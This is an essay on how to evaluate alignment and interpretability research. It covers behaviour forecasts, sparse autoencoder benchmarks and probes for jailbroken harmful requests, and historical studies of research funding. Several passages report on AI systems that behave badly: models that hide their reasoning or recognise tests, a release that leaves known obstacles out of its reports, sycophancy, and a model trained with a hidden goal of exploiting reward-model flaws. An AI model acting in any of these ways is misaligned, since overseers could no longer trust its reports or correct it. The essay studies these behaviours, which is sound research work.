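A record of correct forecasts would be good evidence that a proxy tracks the outcome. Before releasing a model, a developer would use only the proxy to predict how often the model will do something specific in real use, such as exceed its authority, and would publish that prediction. Afterwards someone would measure how often it happened, preferably using a method that doesn't share the proxy's weaknesses. If the forecast and the check both depended on reading the model's reasoning, for example, they could agree and both be wrong because the model hid its reasoning.

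The proxy's forecast should also beat simple alternatives. Suppose the previous model exceeded its authority in 2.0% of real tasks, the proxy predicts 1.0% for the new one, and the true figure is 1.1%. The proxy is wrong by 0.1 percentage points, while someone who assumed no change would be wrong by 0.9. The proxy should also beat a forecast based on general ability alone. Otherwise it may only be measuring general ability, the problem Ren and colleagues found in 2024. One successful forecast could be luck, and the correlation that appeared with seven models but disappeared with 18 suggests that a handful of successes would not be enough either.

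The most persuasive forecasts would be those that predict worse behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after its tests indicated that the model would be more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. If the same difference appears in real use, at about the same size, the tests will have predicted something that no one would have expected from marketing or from a general trend towards better behaviour. Method-led researchers could make the same kind of forecast by using a mechanism they found in one model to predict a particular failure in its successor.

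Forecasts like these can only cover behaviour that is common enough to count and mild enough to survive. Soares would expect them to keep succeeding until the sharp left turn and then fail. Researchers can't rule that out, but they can test how far ahead a proxy works by using results from much weaker models to predict the behaviour of much stronger ones, skipping the generations in between. If the errors grow quickly as the gap widens, accurate forecasts from one release to the next give little reason for confidence about a superintelligent system.

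## What happened when a favoured method was tested on tasks

Researchers first judged sparse autoencoders by the method's own measures and later tested them on tasks, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared. Work at Anthropic made the method popular in October 2023. Over the next fourteen months researchers published at least seven modified versions, usually arguing that the new version reconstructed a model's activations more accurately. In early 2025 several groups asked whether autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't.

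### Small errors and few features

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation *h*, computes a long list of feature values *f*, and uses them to rebuild the activation as *ĥ*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Training sets the numbers in *W* and *b*. Because ReLU turns negative values into zeros, many features are switched off. The list *f* is much longer than *h*, often with tens of thousands of entries, and each feature adds its own direction to the rebuilt activation. In the basic version, training minimises the sum of two terms:

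*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*fᵢ*|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and *λ* sets the strength of that penalty. Later versions mostly changed how the autoencoder limits the number of active features, for example by keeping only the largest few.

This objective was motivated by a theory about why single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A model may represent far more concepts than it has neurons, storing each concept as a direction in its activations and using only a few at a time. If so, an autoencoder that has to rebuild activations from a few features should do so most accurately when those features match the model's concepts. A lower error with the same number of active features therefore seemed to be a sign that the autoencoder's features were closer to those concepts. Nobody could check this directly, because there is no list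 of a language model's concepts.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, explained how the measure can be misleading. An autoencoder of unlimited size could give every possible activation its own feature. It would explain nothing, even though it would make no errors and need only one active feature at a time.

A more realistic problem is feature absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for mammals and another for pigs. A text about a pig activates both, and both add to the penalty. The autoencoder can reduce the penalty without increasing the error by putting the mammal direction into the pig feature, so that the mammal feature comes to mean "any mammal except a pig". Anyone who relies on the mammal feature will then miss the pigs. A feature for deception could similarly miss some kinds of deception.

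Researchers also measured how well the model still predicts text when they replace its activations with the rebuilt ones. They compared this with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

score = (*E*(zeros) − *E*(rebuilt)) / (*E*(zeros) − *E*(original))

Here *E* is the model's prediction error. For example, if the error is 10 with the activations set to zero, 2.2 with the rebuilt activations and 2.0 with the original ones, the score is 97.5%. The score is high partly because setting the activations to zero does so much damage to the model's predictions. Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, later admitted that it hadn't known how small the error needed to be, or what an improvement implied about what autoencoders could do.

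### Harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on whether autoencoders could help detect users who wanted a chatbot to do something harmful. They reasoned that autoencoders should already make something new possible if they were going to be useful for ambitious purposes later.

The researchers expected autoencoders to have an advantage on prompts that differed from the training data. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental clues in its training data. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features from an autoencoder should have fewer chances to do so. The researchers trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts, including harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used 3,850 prompts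 from other sources, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that the probes had not seen.

The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With roughly 5 to 20 features, they did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the autoencoders on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

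Another experiment suggested that the autoencoders were discarding relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. This loss would be hard to detect from an average measure of reconstruction, because the missing information mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts.

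The task could hardly have shown that autoencoders were better, because the linear probe was so close to perfect that no other probe could have beaten it by more than about 0.001. It could still show that they were worse. This limit doesn't explain the failed prediction, since the autoencoder probes could have matched the linear probe and didn't.

The team also couldn't tell why the prediction had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would struggle. The autoencoders may instead have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. They may also have had features for the misleading clues, so using only a few features gave no protection against those clues. Better training could fix some of these problems but not the first. In hindsight, the team was unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should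 have won.

Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified a change of direction. But other groups had found similar problems with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and clear successes were rare. The team gave basic research on autoencoders less priority and turned to subjects including comparisons between models and the study of model organisms. It kept autoencoders as a tool but suspected that the field had invested too much in them. It advised anyone who continued the work to stop trying to improve reconstruction and to study the flaws that limited autoencoders' performance on tasks.

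### A fairer chance on 113 datasets

One task might have been a bad match for the method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested it on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a tweet was happy. They then looked for conditions in which autoencoders ought to help.

Comparing many methods on many datasets makes lucky wins likely. To guard against this, the researchers imagined someone who already had five standard kinds of classifier, and asked whether that person would do better with autoencoder probes as well. For each dataset, the person picks the method that does best on validation data, which is separate from the final test:

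benefit = test score with autoencoder probes available − test score without them

Choosing a method by its validation score can lower the test score, because a method may do well on the validation data by luck and then do badly on the test. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

The researchers then made the problem harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples and varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Under these conditions, the procedure chose autoencoder probes for up to 40 datasets, with no meaningful average gain. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, autoencoder probes did no better when up to half the training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

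One feature seemed to represent mentions of living rooms, and it scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The feature represented something narrower than its label suggested, which a test in English alone would not have shown.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for autoencoders, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain why their own results differed. The Anthropic researchers had combined information from every word in a prompt, whereas Kantamneni's team had used only the last word. When the team copied the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, autoencoders' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they built a better baseline that could also use every word. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recall that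 they had wanted autoencoders to win, and that they were repeatedly misled by promising results until they looked hard for a strong baseline.

### Steering and the trouble with labels

Probing tests whether a method can detect a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether a method could make a model express one. Each test used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from published labels of autoencoder features. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. The detection test included passages that used a related word in a different sense.

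For steering, another language model gave each reply a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the user's instruction (*r*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score was:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*)

A zero for any of these makes the whole score zero, so a method gets no credit if it makes the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the question. The results are averages over two layers in each of two small Gemma 2 models from Google.

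| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a few added weights) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a learned direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
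| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Autoencoders steered better than linear probes but far worse than prompting. Their detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used the labelled examples to choose features instead of relying on the published labels. The autoencoders often contained a good feature for a concept, but under another label. However, finding it took the same examples that a probe needs, and a classifier that only counted words did about as well. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result.

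The comparison with prompting also favours the baseline, because developers train chatbots to follow prompts. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants a reply about a bridge, but it might matter to someone investigating a model that may be hiding something, since the model can refuse a prompt or recognise it as a test.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to fix the method by replacing the labels. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a check for influence on the model's output. On several of the forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. On the larger of the two Gemma models, LoRA had scored around 0.6 and the original autoencoder features less than 0.2, so this is a large improvement, though prompting was still better.

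Part of the improvement may have come from easier concepts with simpler labels, since prompting also scored higher when Jørgensen and Hansen reran it on the new labels. They didn't rerun LoRA, so they compared autoencoders on the new concepts with LoRA on the old ones. Still, the selected features influenced the concept named in their labels almost as reliably as prompting did, and features selected without the check for influence steered nearly as well. This is decent evidence that the labels described something real. However, Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and doubt that it is useful in products.

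### Whether the newer versions were better

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight versions of autoencoders on their probing tasks. The newer ones did slightly better, but the differences weren't statistically significant. This weakens the case that the work of 2024 was making autoencoders more useful, even if they still lost to baselines. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers suggest that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

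Karvonen and colleagues examined the same issue with more than 200 autoencoders and eight kinds of measurement. These included reconstruction, whether a single feature matched a known concept, whether a language model could use a feature's description to predict when the feature would be active, and whether researchers could change one fact without disturbing others. For the last of these, they tried, for example, to make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the local language.

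The usual measures and the task results differed most clearly for Matryoshka, an autoencoder that learns several nested dictionaries of increasing size. It was slightly worse than its rivals on those measures but substantially better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with size. A researcher judging by reconstruction alone would have rejected it. However, simple baselines still beat autoencoders on several tasks, so the best autoencoder wasn't necessarily the best tool.

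Artificial data allows a direct test of reconstruction, because researchers choose the true features themselves and can count how many an autoencoder finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports one such test, in which three of four leading versions recovered only 7–9% of the true features while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but the result disproves the general assumption that good reconstruction requires finding the right features.

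The task-based measures also have problems. Chanin (2026), who had helped build SAEBench, later checked six of its measurements for reliability in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two shouldn't be used at all. Both involve switching off features and seeing how a classifier changes, and under some settings their scores got worse the longer an autoencoder trained. One was also very noisy. At one setting, its average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. The Matryoshka version had done best on both measurements, so part of the evidence in its favour is now doubtful.

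Chanin also compared four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders, training each three times. Only 7 of the 34 measures reliably distinguished the four, and four of those seven measured reconstruction or similar properties. So the measures that researchers relied on in 2024 were precise but had an uncertain connection to usefulness, while most of the more relevant ones were too noisy to guide small design choices. The most reliable task-based measure used the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled, so work that produced a negative result about autoencoders also provided one of the better tools for improving them.

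### Looking for something without a name

All the probing and steering tests began with a concept that someone had already named. Google DeepMind concluded that autoencoders are most useful when researchers have no such concept in mind and want to notice unexpected things about a model. When researchers know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a dataset for it. Generating the examples for one concept now costs less than a cent, according to the figures in AxBench.

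The team's failed experiment on harmful intent included a small success of this kind. While checking which features best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, the researchers noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. The researchers removed this and similar clues before running the final comparison. The linear probe therefore benefited from a discovery made with the competing method, and might have done worse without it.

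Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a feature that responded to punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. In a well-known grammar dataset, a feature for ungrammatical text kept responding to sentences marked as correct. The researchers then took a vote of three language models on a sample of 1,000 sentences, and the results differed from a quarter of the labels. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, this single feature was considerably more accurate than a classifier trained on the dataset. The researchers could also have found both problems by looking at what most strongly activated an ordinary linear classifier, but autoencoders were convenient because public websites already describe their features.

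The best-known success in finding something hidden is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' replies during training. Four teams that didn't know the goal then investigated the model, and three found it. Between them, these three teams used autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team was the only one with access to neither the model's internals nor its training data.

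The task had a clear outcome, because each team either found the goal or didn't, but it is hard to say how much the autoencoders helped. The successful teams had other useful kinds of access, and a good text search of the training data could have solved the problem too. When a simple method also works, the original success is less impressive than it looked, and problems suited to interpretability may be rarer than researchers thought. Similarly, researchers had earlier used autoencoder features to remove gender bias from a classifier of people's professions, but deleting gendered words from the text turned out to work well too.

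Autoencoders have also been useful for specific practical tasks. For example, Nguyen and colleagues used probes built on autoencoder features to detect personal information in text. Such results show that autoencoders can be good enough for real work, but to show that they were needed, researchers would have to compare these probes with equally carefully built probes on the original activations.

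Tests from 2026 are a better test of the claim about discovery, because the investigator must find a behaviour without being told what it is. In the AuditBench example about AI regulation, an investigator with an autoencoder found the planted behaviour much more often than one that could only chat with the model, which supports Google DeepMind's view of what the method is for. But investigators with the best prompting tools found it even more often, so simple baselines can outperform autoencoders at discovery too.

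Like sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders learn by reconstructing activations, but their developers judged them by how much understanding they gave and by how well they helped in the search for a concealed motivation. They reported both kinds of evidence together, whereas most of the rigorous comparisons of sparse autoencoders came more than a year after that method became popular.

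### Whether earlier tests would have saved time

Google DeepMind thinks it progressed much more slowly in 2024 than it could have, because it judged autoencoders by reconstruction and sparsity instead of by proxy tasks. Six months after the method became popular, the team had learned little about whether it would lead to an interpretable account of any activation. If so, a few weeks of testing might have saved the field a lot of work.

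The dates support only a modest version of this claim. About fifteen months passed between Anthropic's work in October 2023 and AxBench in January 2025, so earlier tests could have saved many people months of work, but not years. The three main negative studies also relied on Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in August 2024. Before then, few outside researchers could have run comparable tests on models of that size. The team's complaint applies most strongly to its own work, because it had the autoencoders before they were public.

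The gap between autoencoders and simple baselines was wide enough to see with any of the versions available in 2024. An early test would probably have shown it, and might have persuaded some researchers to work on something else. But the differences between versions were too small for Kantamneni and colleagues to distinguish reliably with 113 datasets, so testing on tasks would not have helped researchers who had decided to continue choose which design to pursue.

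One objection is that the tests were unfair because they favoured simple methods. Anyone who can label examples of a concept can train a probe on it directly, so a method that learns without labels should be expected to lose. The near-perfect probe for harmful intent and the comparison with prompting both give this objection some force. Nor can anyone train a probe this way for something they wouldn't think to label. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a technique from the mathematics of waves. A researcher who looked only for the steps people use in arithmetic would have missed this, though the people who worked out how the network did it didn't need an autoencoder.

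The researchers chose conditions in which they expected autoencoders to win, such as scarce data and unfamiliar prompts, and gave their reasons beforehand. When those predictions fail, the case for the method weakens, even if some other task would have suited it better. Those who defend it as a tool for discovery also need to say what would count as failure. If every unexpected finding counts in the method's favour and every failure is blamed on the task, no result could count against it. Auditing games test discovery more fairly, but only for flaws that somebody has planted. Nobody can score a search for an unknown flaw until someone finds that flaw by other means.

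The results justify Google DeepMind's decision to spend less on autoencoders better than they would justify abandoning them. Several groups have found evidence against autoencoders as a general solution, across many datasets. The evidence that autoencoders help people notice unexpected things is real, but it consists mostly of individual cases, and simpler methods often work as well. This is a better reason to keep existing autoencoders available, which costs little, than to train expensive new ones.

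Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, drew a more hopeful conclusion about interpretability as a whole. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), he points out that researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end. He also argues that interpretability has contributed to most major advances in AI, because those advances followed from studying how networks behave. For example, researchers found the limits of an early method for encoding the position of each word in a text, then developed better methods that helped models handle much longer documents.

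This defence depends on a generous definition of interpretability, one that includes informal analysis and guesswork about networks. The dispute over autoencoders is about whether a particular, expensive technique deserves further investment, and funders can learn little about that from a long record of useful analysis. Potts's own study of steering is more relevant to their decision than his history of the field.

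Potts also says he has no success story to offer on safety. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without identifying any circuit or feature. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term and also invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

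Tests had begun to fail in roughly this way by the end of the following month, when Anthropic published its steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those experiments come close to the success story Potts wanted, although they didn't depend on a fuller understanding of the model.

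## What the history of science says about directed research and persistence

Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders less than a year and a half after the method became popular. Whether that was a fair trial depends partly on how long useful methods usually take to show results. Both sides of the dispute cite history. Ngo uses Newton and Darwin to show what curiosity can achieve, while Hendrycks and Woodside point to fields that advanced by measuring results. Such examples are easy to find, so it is better to start with studies that chose their cases more systematically.

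### Two studies of where innovations came from

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know which of the research it paid for had been useful. Teams of scientists and engineers took 20 recent weapon systems and other military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. They looked for technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked, then traced it back to the "events" that made it possible, each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes 710 of these events.

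The results strongly favoured directed research. About 91% of the events were advances in technology and 9% were advances in science. Only 0.3% of the events were undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. In 61% of the events, the researchers were trying to meet a requirement of a specific system.

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, soon commissioned a study of its own. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen solid). Of the roughly 340 events it examines, about 70% were "non-mission" research, which had no practical goal, 20% were mission-oriented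 research, and 10% were development and application.

Much of this disagreement comes from how far back each group looked. Hindsight's teams counted only work done after the Second World War, which gave them a window of about 20 years. The TRACES investigators went back as far as the 1850s, and found that non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before an innovation. Their figures also show how much of each kind of research was still to come as the innovation approached:

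| Time before the innovation | Non-mission research still to come | Mission-oriented research still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 70% | 78% |
| 20 years | 30% | 62% |
| 10 years | 15% | 38% |

If TRACES had looked back only 20 years, then out of every 100 events it would have kept 21 of the 70 non-mission ones, about 12 of the 20 mission-oriented ones and at most 10 from development. The non-mission share would have fallen from 70% to about half, or a little more if some of the development work was older. Hindsight's data also suggest that a short window is more likely to miss undirected research. Directed basic research typically reached a weapon system about nine years after someone had the idea, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

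The window can't explain the whole gap, because half is still far more than 0.3%. Hindsight also excluded any knowledge that the old and new systems shared. A guided missile depends on Newton's laws, but so did the missile it replaced, so Hindsight didn't count those laws. Its final report acknowledges this indirectly, suggesting that undirected research is useful largely through what engineers learn as undergraduates. The choice of cases also mattered, since an electron microscope depends on new physics more obviously than an improved missile does.

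Each sponsor also got a result that suited it, and at least one adjusted the wording. A draft of Hindsight's early report said recent undirected science had contributed very little to the systems the report covered. After agencies that support basic research expressed concern, the published version said instead that science had contributed most when it was oriented towards a need.

A more basic problem is that both groups started from successes and worked backwards. They estimated one probability, but a funder needs another:

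P(research was undirected | it proved useful) ≠ P(research proves useful | it is undirected)

If directed projects outnumber undirected ones by nine to one and both kinds are equally likely to succeed, directed research will produce 90% of the useful results without being any better. To learn which kind is more likely to succeed, someone would also have to count the projects that produced nothing useful.

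Hindsight's details are more useful than its headline percentages. Many of the weapon systems it studied relied on four bodies of science: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of this research was not tied to a particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew exactly what was holding design engineers back. Google DeepMind wants researchers to explore in a similar way, with a practical problem in mind but no fixed task at first.

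The investigators also noticed that some important ideas came from scientists whose peers disagreed with their approach. In each case they examined, the scientist broke away from the group, moved elsewhere and found new funding. The report concludes that every field needs several sources of funding. So a study that supporters of directed research cite also contains a good argument for a portfolio.

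### Scientists with permission to fail

Tracing innovations backwards can't show what the same scientists would have done under different rules. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) came closer by comparing two ways of funding biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, supports people instead of projects. It appointed scientists for five years at a time, was lenient at the first review, and let them change direction. Scientists with ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health had to propose a specific project, usually lasting three to five years, and could lose their funding if the project failed.

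HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, who would probably have done well anyway. The researchers therefore compared 73 of its appointees with nearly 400 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group, then compared how each group's output changed:

effect = (HHMI after − HHMI before) − (others after − others before)

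This removes any advantage the HHMI scientists already had, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

By this estimate, HHMI's support led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign that the scientists were taking bigger risks, and also found that they moved into new topics.

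The rise in failures is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it looks, because if total output rose by 39% and failures by 35%, the share of papers that failed hardly changed. The share that reached the top 1% rose by about 40%. On these rough figures, the scientists had more big successes without a higher rate of failure, whereas taking more risks is usually expected to raise both.

HHMI may also have picked people who were about to do their best work, and comparing past records can't fully rule this out. Its scientists received generous funding and a prestigious title along with their freedom, and the study can't separate the effects of these. Prestige may itself attract citations, which measure attention from other scientists and so are a proxy for importance.

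Even so, this is the best evidence that secure funding helps good researchers do original work. It conflicts less with Google DeepMind's advice than it may seem to, because the team's two-week limit applies to a single idea, and a researcher whom HHMI funds for five years could still drop an unpromising idea after two weeks. The study does count against funders who require applicants to name their results in advance. It is weaker evidence about novices, because HHMI's appointees had already shown good judgement, much like the experienced researchers whom Google DeepMind would exempt from its stricter rules.

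### A shared test for speech recognition

Speech recognition offers the strongest precedent for organising research around outcomes. In the 1960s the engineer John Pierce criticised work on machine translation and speech recognition so harshly that American funding dried up. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US military research agency DARPA, with reviving the funding in the mid-1980s. Pierce had accused researchers of attracting money through glamour and deceit, and Wayne responded by making them take tests whose results would mean something to their sponsors.

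This became known as the common task method. Every team receives the same recordings and transcripts to develop its system. The organisers keep other recordings back, then run a competition in which each team transcribes them and a neutral referee scores the results. Teams can use any method they like. The usual score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

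If someone says ten words, and the system gets one wrong and leaves one out, the error rate is 20%.

A fixed score made it hard to pass off an impressive demonstration as progress. It also let a small team with a good idea prove itself to people who disliked its approach. Systems that learned statistical patterns from recordings overtook systems built on experts' rules about speech, without anyone having to settle the theoretical argument first.

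The organisers also replaced their tests. One early collection, Resource Management, served DARPA's programme for about five years. Its successor supported work on much larger vocabularies, natural grammar and spontaneous speech. Researchers knew that a good score didn't guarantee good performance elsewhere, and one rule of thumb was that systems did two to four times worse in the field than in an evaluation.

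That gap is large, but speech researchers could measure it, because anyone can listen to a recording and check the transcript. The word error rate was also a close measure of what sponsors wanted. Alignment researchers have no such check on whether a future system will be honest. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a recording stays the same.

Even in speech recognition, some researchers thought the competitions were narrowing the field. Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan made this complaint in their 1996 paper *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*. A new approach usually does worse at first than one that many teams have refined for years. They argued that researchers who must improve the score every year will avoid new approaches, so the field should accept higher error rates for a while. Bourlard and Morgan had a particular alternative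 in mind, as they had spent years combining neural networks with the standard statistical models.

### Neural networks before they won

Neural networks had already fallen out of favour once. Frank Rosenblatt developed an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not solve some basic problems, and interest declined. It revived in the 1980s, when researchers popularised a practical way of training networks with several layers.

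Through much of the 1990s and 2000s, however, other methods matched or beat neural networks on many standard tests. Support vector machines, for example, were easier to train and had a clearer mathematical theory, so most researchers sensibly used them. Small groups, including those around Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, kept working on neural networks, with some support from 2004 from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

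Then the results improved quickly. In 2011, a team at Microsoft used a deep network to cut the word error rate on a standard test of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. The following year, Hinton and two of his students won the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs. The correct answer was missing from their network's top five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry.

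If funders had always backed only the method with the best scores, these groups might have disbanded long before 2011. This history supports Amodei's case for persistence.

The rest of the field changed its mind because neural networks did much better on tests that sceptics already accepted, not because the groups had persisted. People with no stake in neural networks ran those tests. Without the tests, the argument might have gone on much longer. By the late 1990s, banks were already using LeCun's networks to read handwritten cheques, so a researcher who checked for practical value every few years would have found some.

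Neural networks needed more than persistence to succeed. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 learned from more than a million labelled photographs and ran on graphics processors, neither of which was available to researchers in the early 1990s. Anyone who cites neural networks to defend a struggling method should be able to say what the method still lacks and why that is likely to arrive in time.

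The example of neural networks has the same bias as Hindsight and TRACES, since people tell the story only because neural networks won. In 1984, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to give computers common sense by writing down millions of facts and rules by hand. He worked on it for almost 40 years. It found some commercial uses but never came close to the general intelligence he hoped for. In 1995, an outsider would have struggled to tell which of these two stubborn minorities deserved support.

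### When a community gives up too soon

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Kevin Zollman (2009) shows how a community can abandon the better of two methods even though everyone in it is reasonable and honest. Unlike Kitcher and Strevens, he assumes that scientists must learn how promising each method is by trying it and reading one another's results.

Each scientist in the model begins with an estimate of how often each method works. Two numbers represent this estimate, *α* and *β*, which behave like imaginary past successes and failures. After *n* real trials with *s* successes, the estimate becomes:

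expected success rate = (*α* + *s*) / (*α* + *β* + *n*)

Everyone then uses whichever method looks better to them, sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to, and updates again.

Suppose doctors expect an old treatment to work half the time and a new one to work 67% of the time (*α* = 2 and *β* = 1). The new treatment really is better, but by bad luck only three of the first ten patients recover, and the estimate for it falls to 5/13, or 38%. If every doctor sees these results, they all go back to the old treatment and stop collecting evidence that could reveal the mistake.

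The community can avoid this if some doctors don't hear about the early results and carry on, or if some are stubborn. A doctor who starts with *α* = 200 and *β* = 100 has the same initial estimate of 67%, but still expects 65% after the same ten patients. But Zollman found that when poor communication is combined with extreme stubbornness, the disagreement continues indefinitely and the community never settles on the better method.

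Zollman's historical example is the peptic ulcer. Early in the twentieth century, some doctors thought bacteria caused ulcers and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, reported that he had examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then concentrated on acid. When a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics, the authorities fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the bacterial explanation in the early 1980s after finding a new kind of bacterium in patients' stomachs. A conference that accepted about 90% of submissions rejected their first paper, but they were right and later won a Nobel Prize. On Zollman's account, doctors might have found the cause decades earlier if Palmer's result had spread more slowly or a few stubborn researchers had ignored it.

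The history may not fit the model, though. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) reports a computer-assisted analysis of the medical literature from before and after Palmer's study. The analysis suggests that doctors had given up on the bacterial hypothesis before he published. If so, they did abandon a good idea too early, but not because one misleading study spread rapidly.

The recommendation drawn from the model, to reduce communication, has also held up poorly. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran this kind of model with a wider range of settings. Poorly connected communities did better only when the problem was hard, which in the model means few scientists, few trials each, and a better method that is only slightly better. In other conditions, sharing results did not reduce accuracy, and the community reached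 the truth sooner. In a preprint of the paper, Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

A calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 60%. In a trial with 100 patients, the new treatment will look worse than the old one only about 2% of the time. If the new treatment works 51% of the time, it will look worse in about 40% of such trials, and researchers would need about 10,000 patients to bring that down to 2%. Misleading results are common only in the harder case, so that is the only case where stopping their spread helps much.

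Alignment contains both kinds of problem. The gap between sparse autoencoders and simple baselines was wide, so researchers lost little by sharing those results quickly. The differences between autoencoder designs were small and the measurements noisy, so researchers could easily abandon a promising design because of unlucky results.

A funder can prevent this without anyone hiding results, by paying a few people to continue with an approach that most of the field has dropped. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare several ways of keeping alternatives alive. They favour having funders coordinate research topics, and they also support requiring companies to share their research. They warn that measures to preserve diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. The harm is greater when people urgently need the answer.

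### Deadlines and second chances

Millions of people suffered before the mistake about ulcers was corrected, but antibiotics were just as useful in the 1990s as they would have been in the 1960s. Neural networks were also just as valuable despite arriving late. An alignment method delayed for that long may come too late to be useful.

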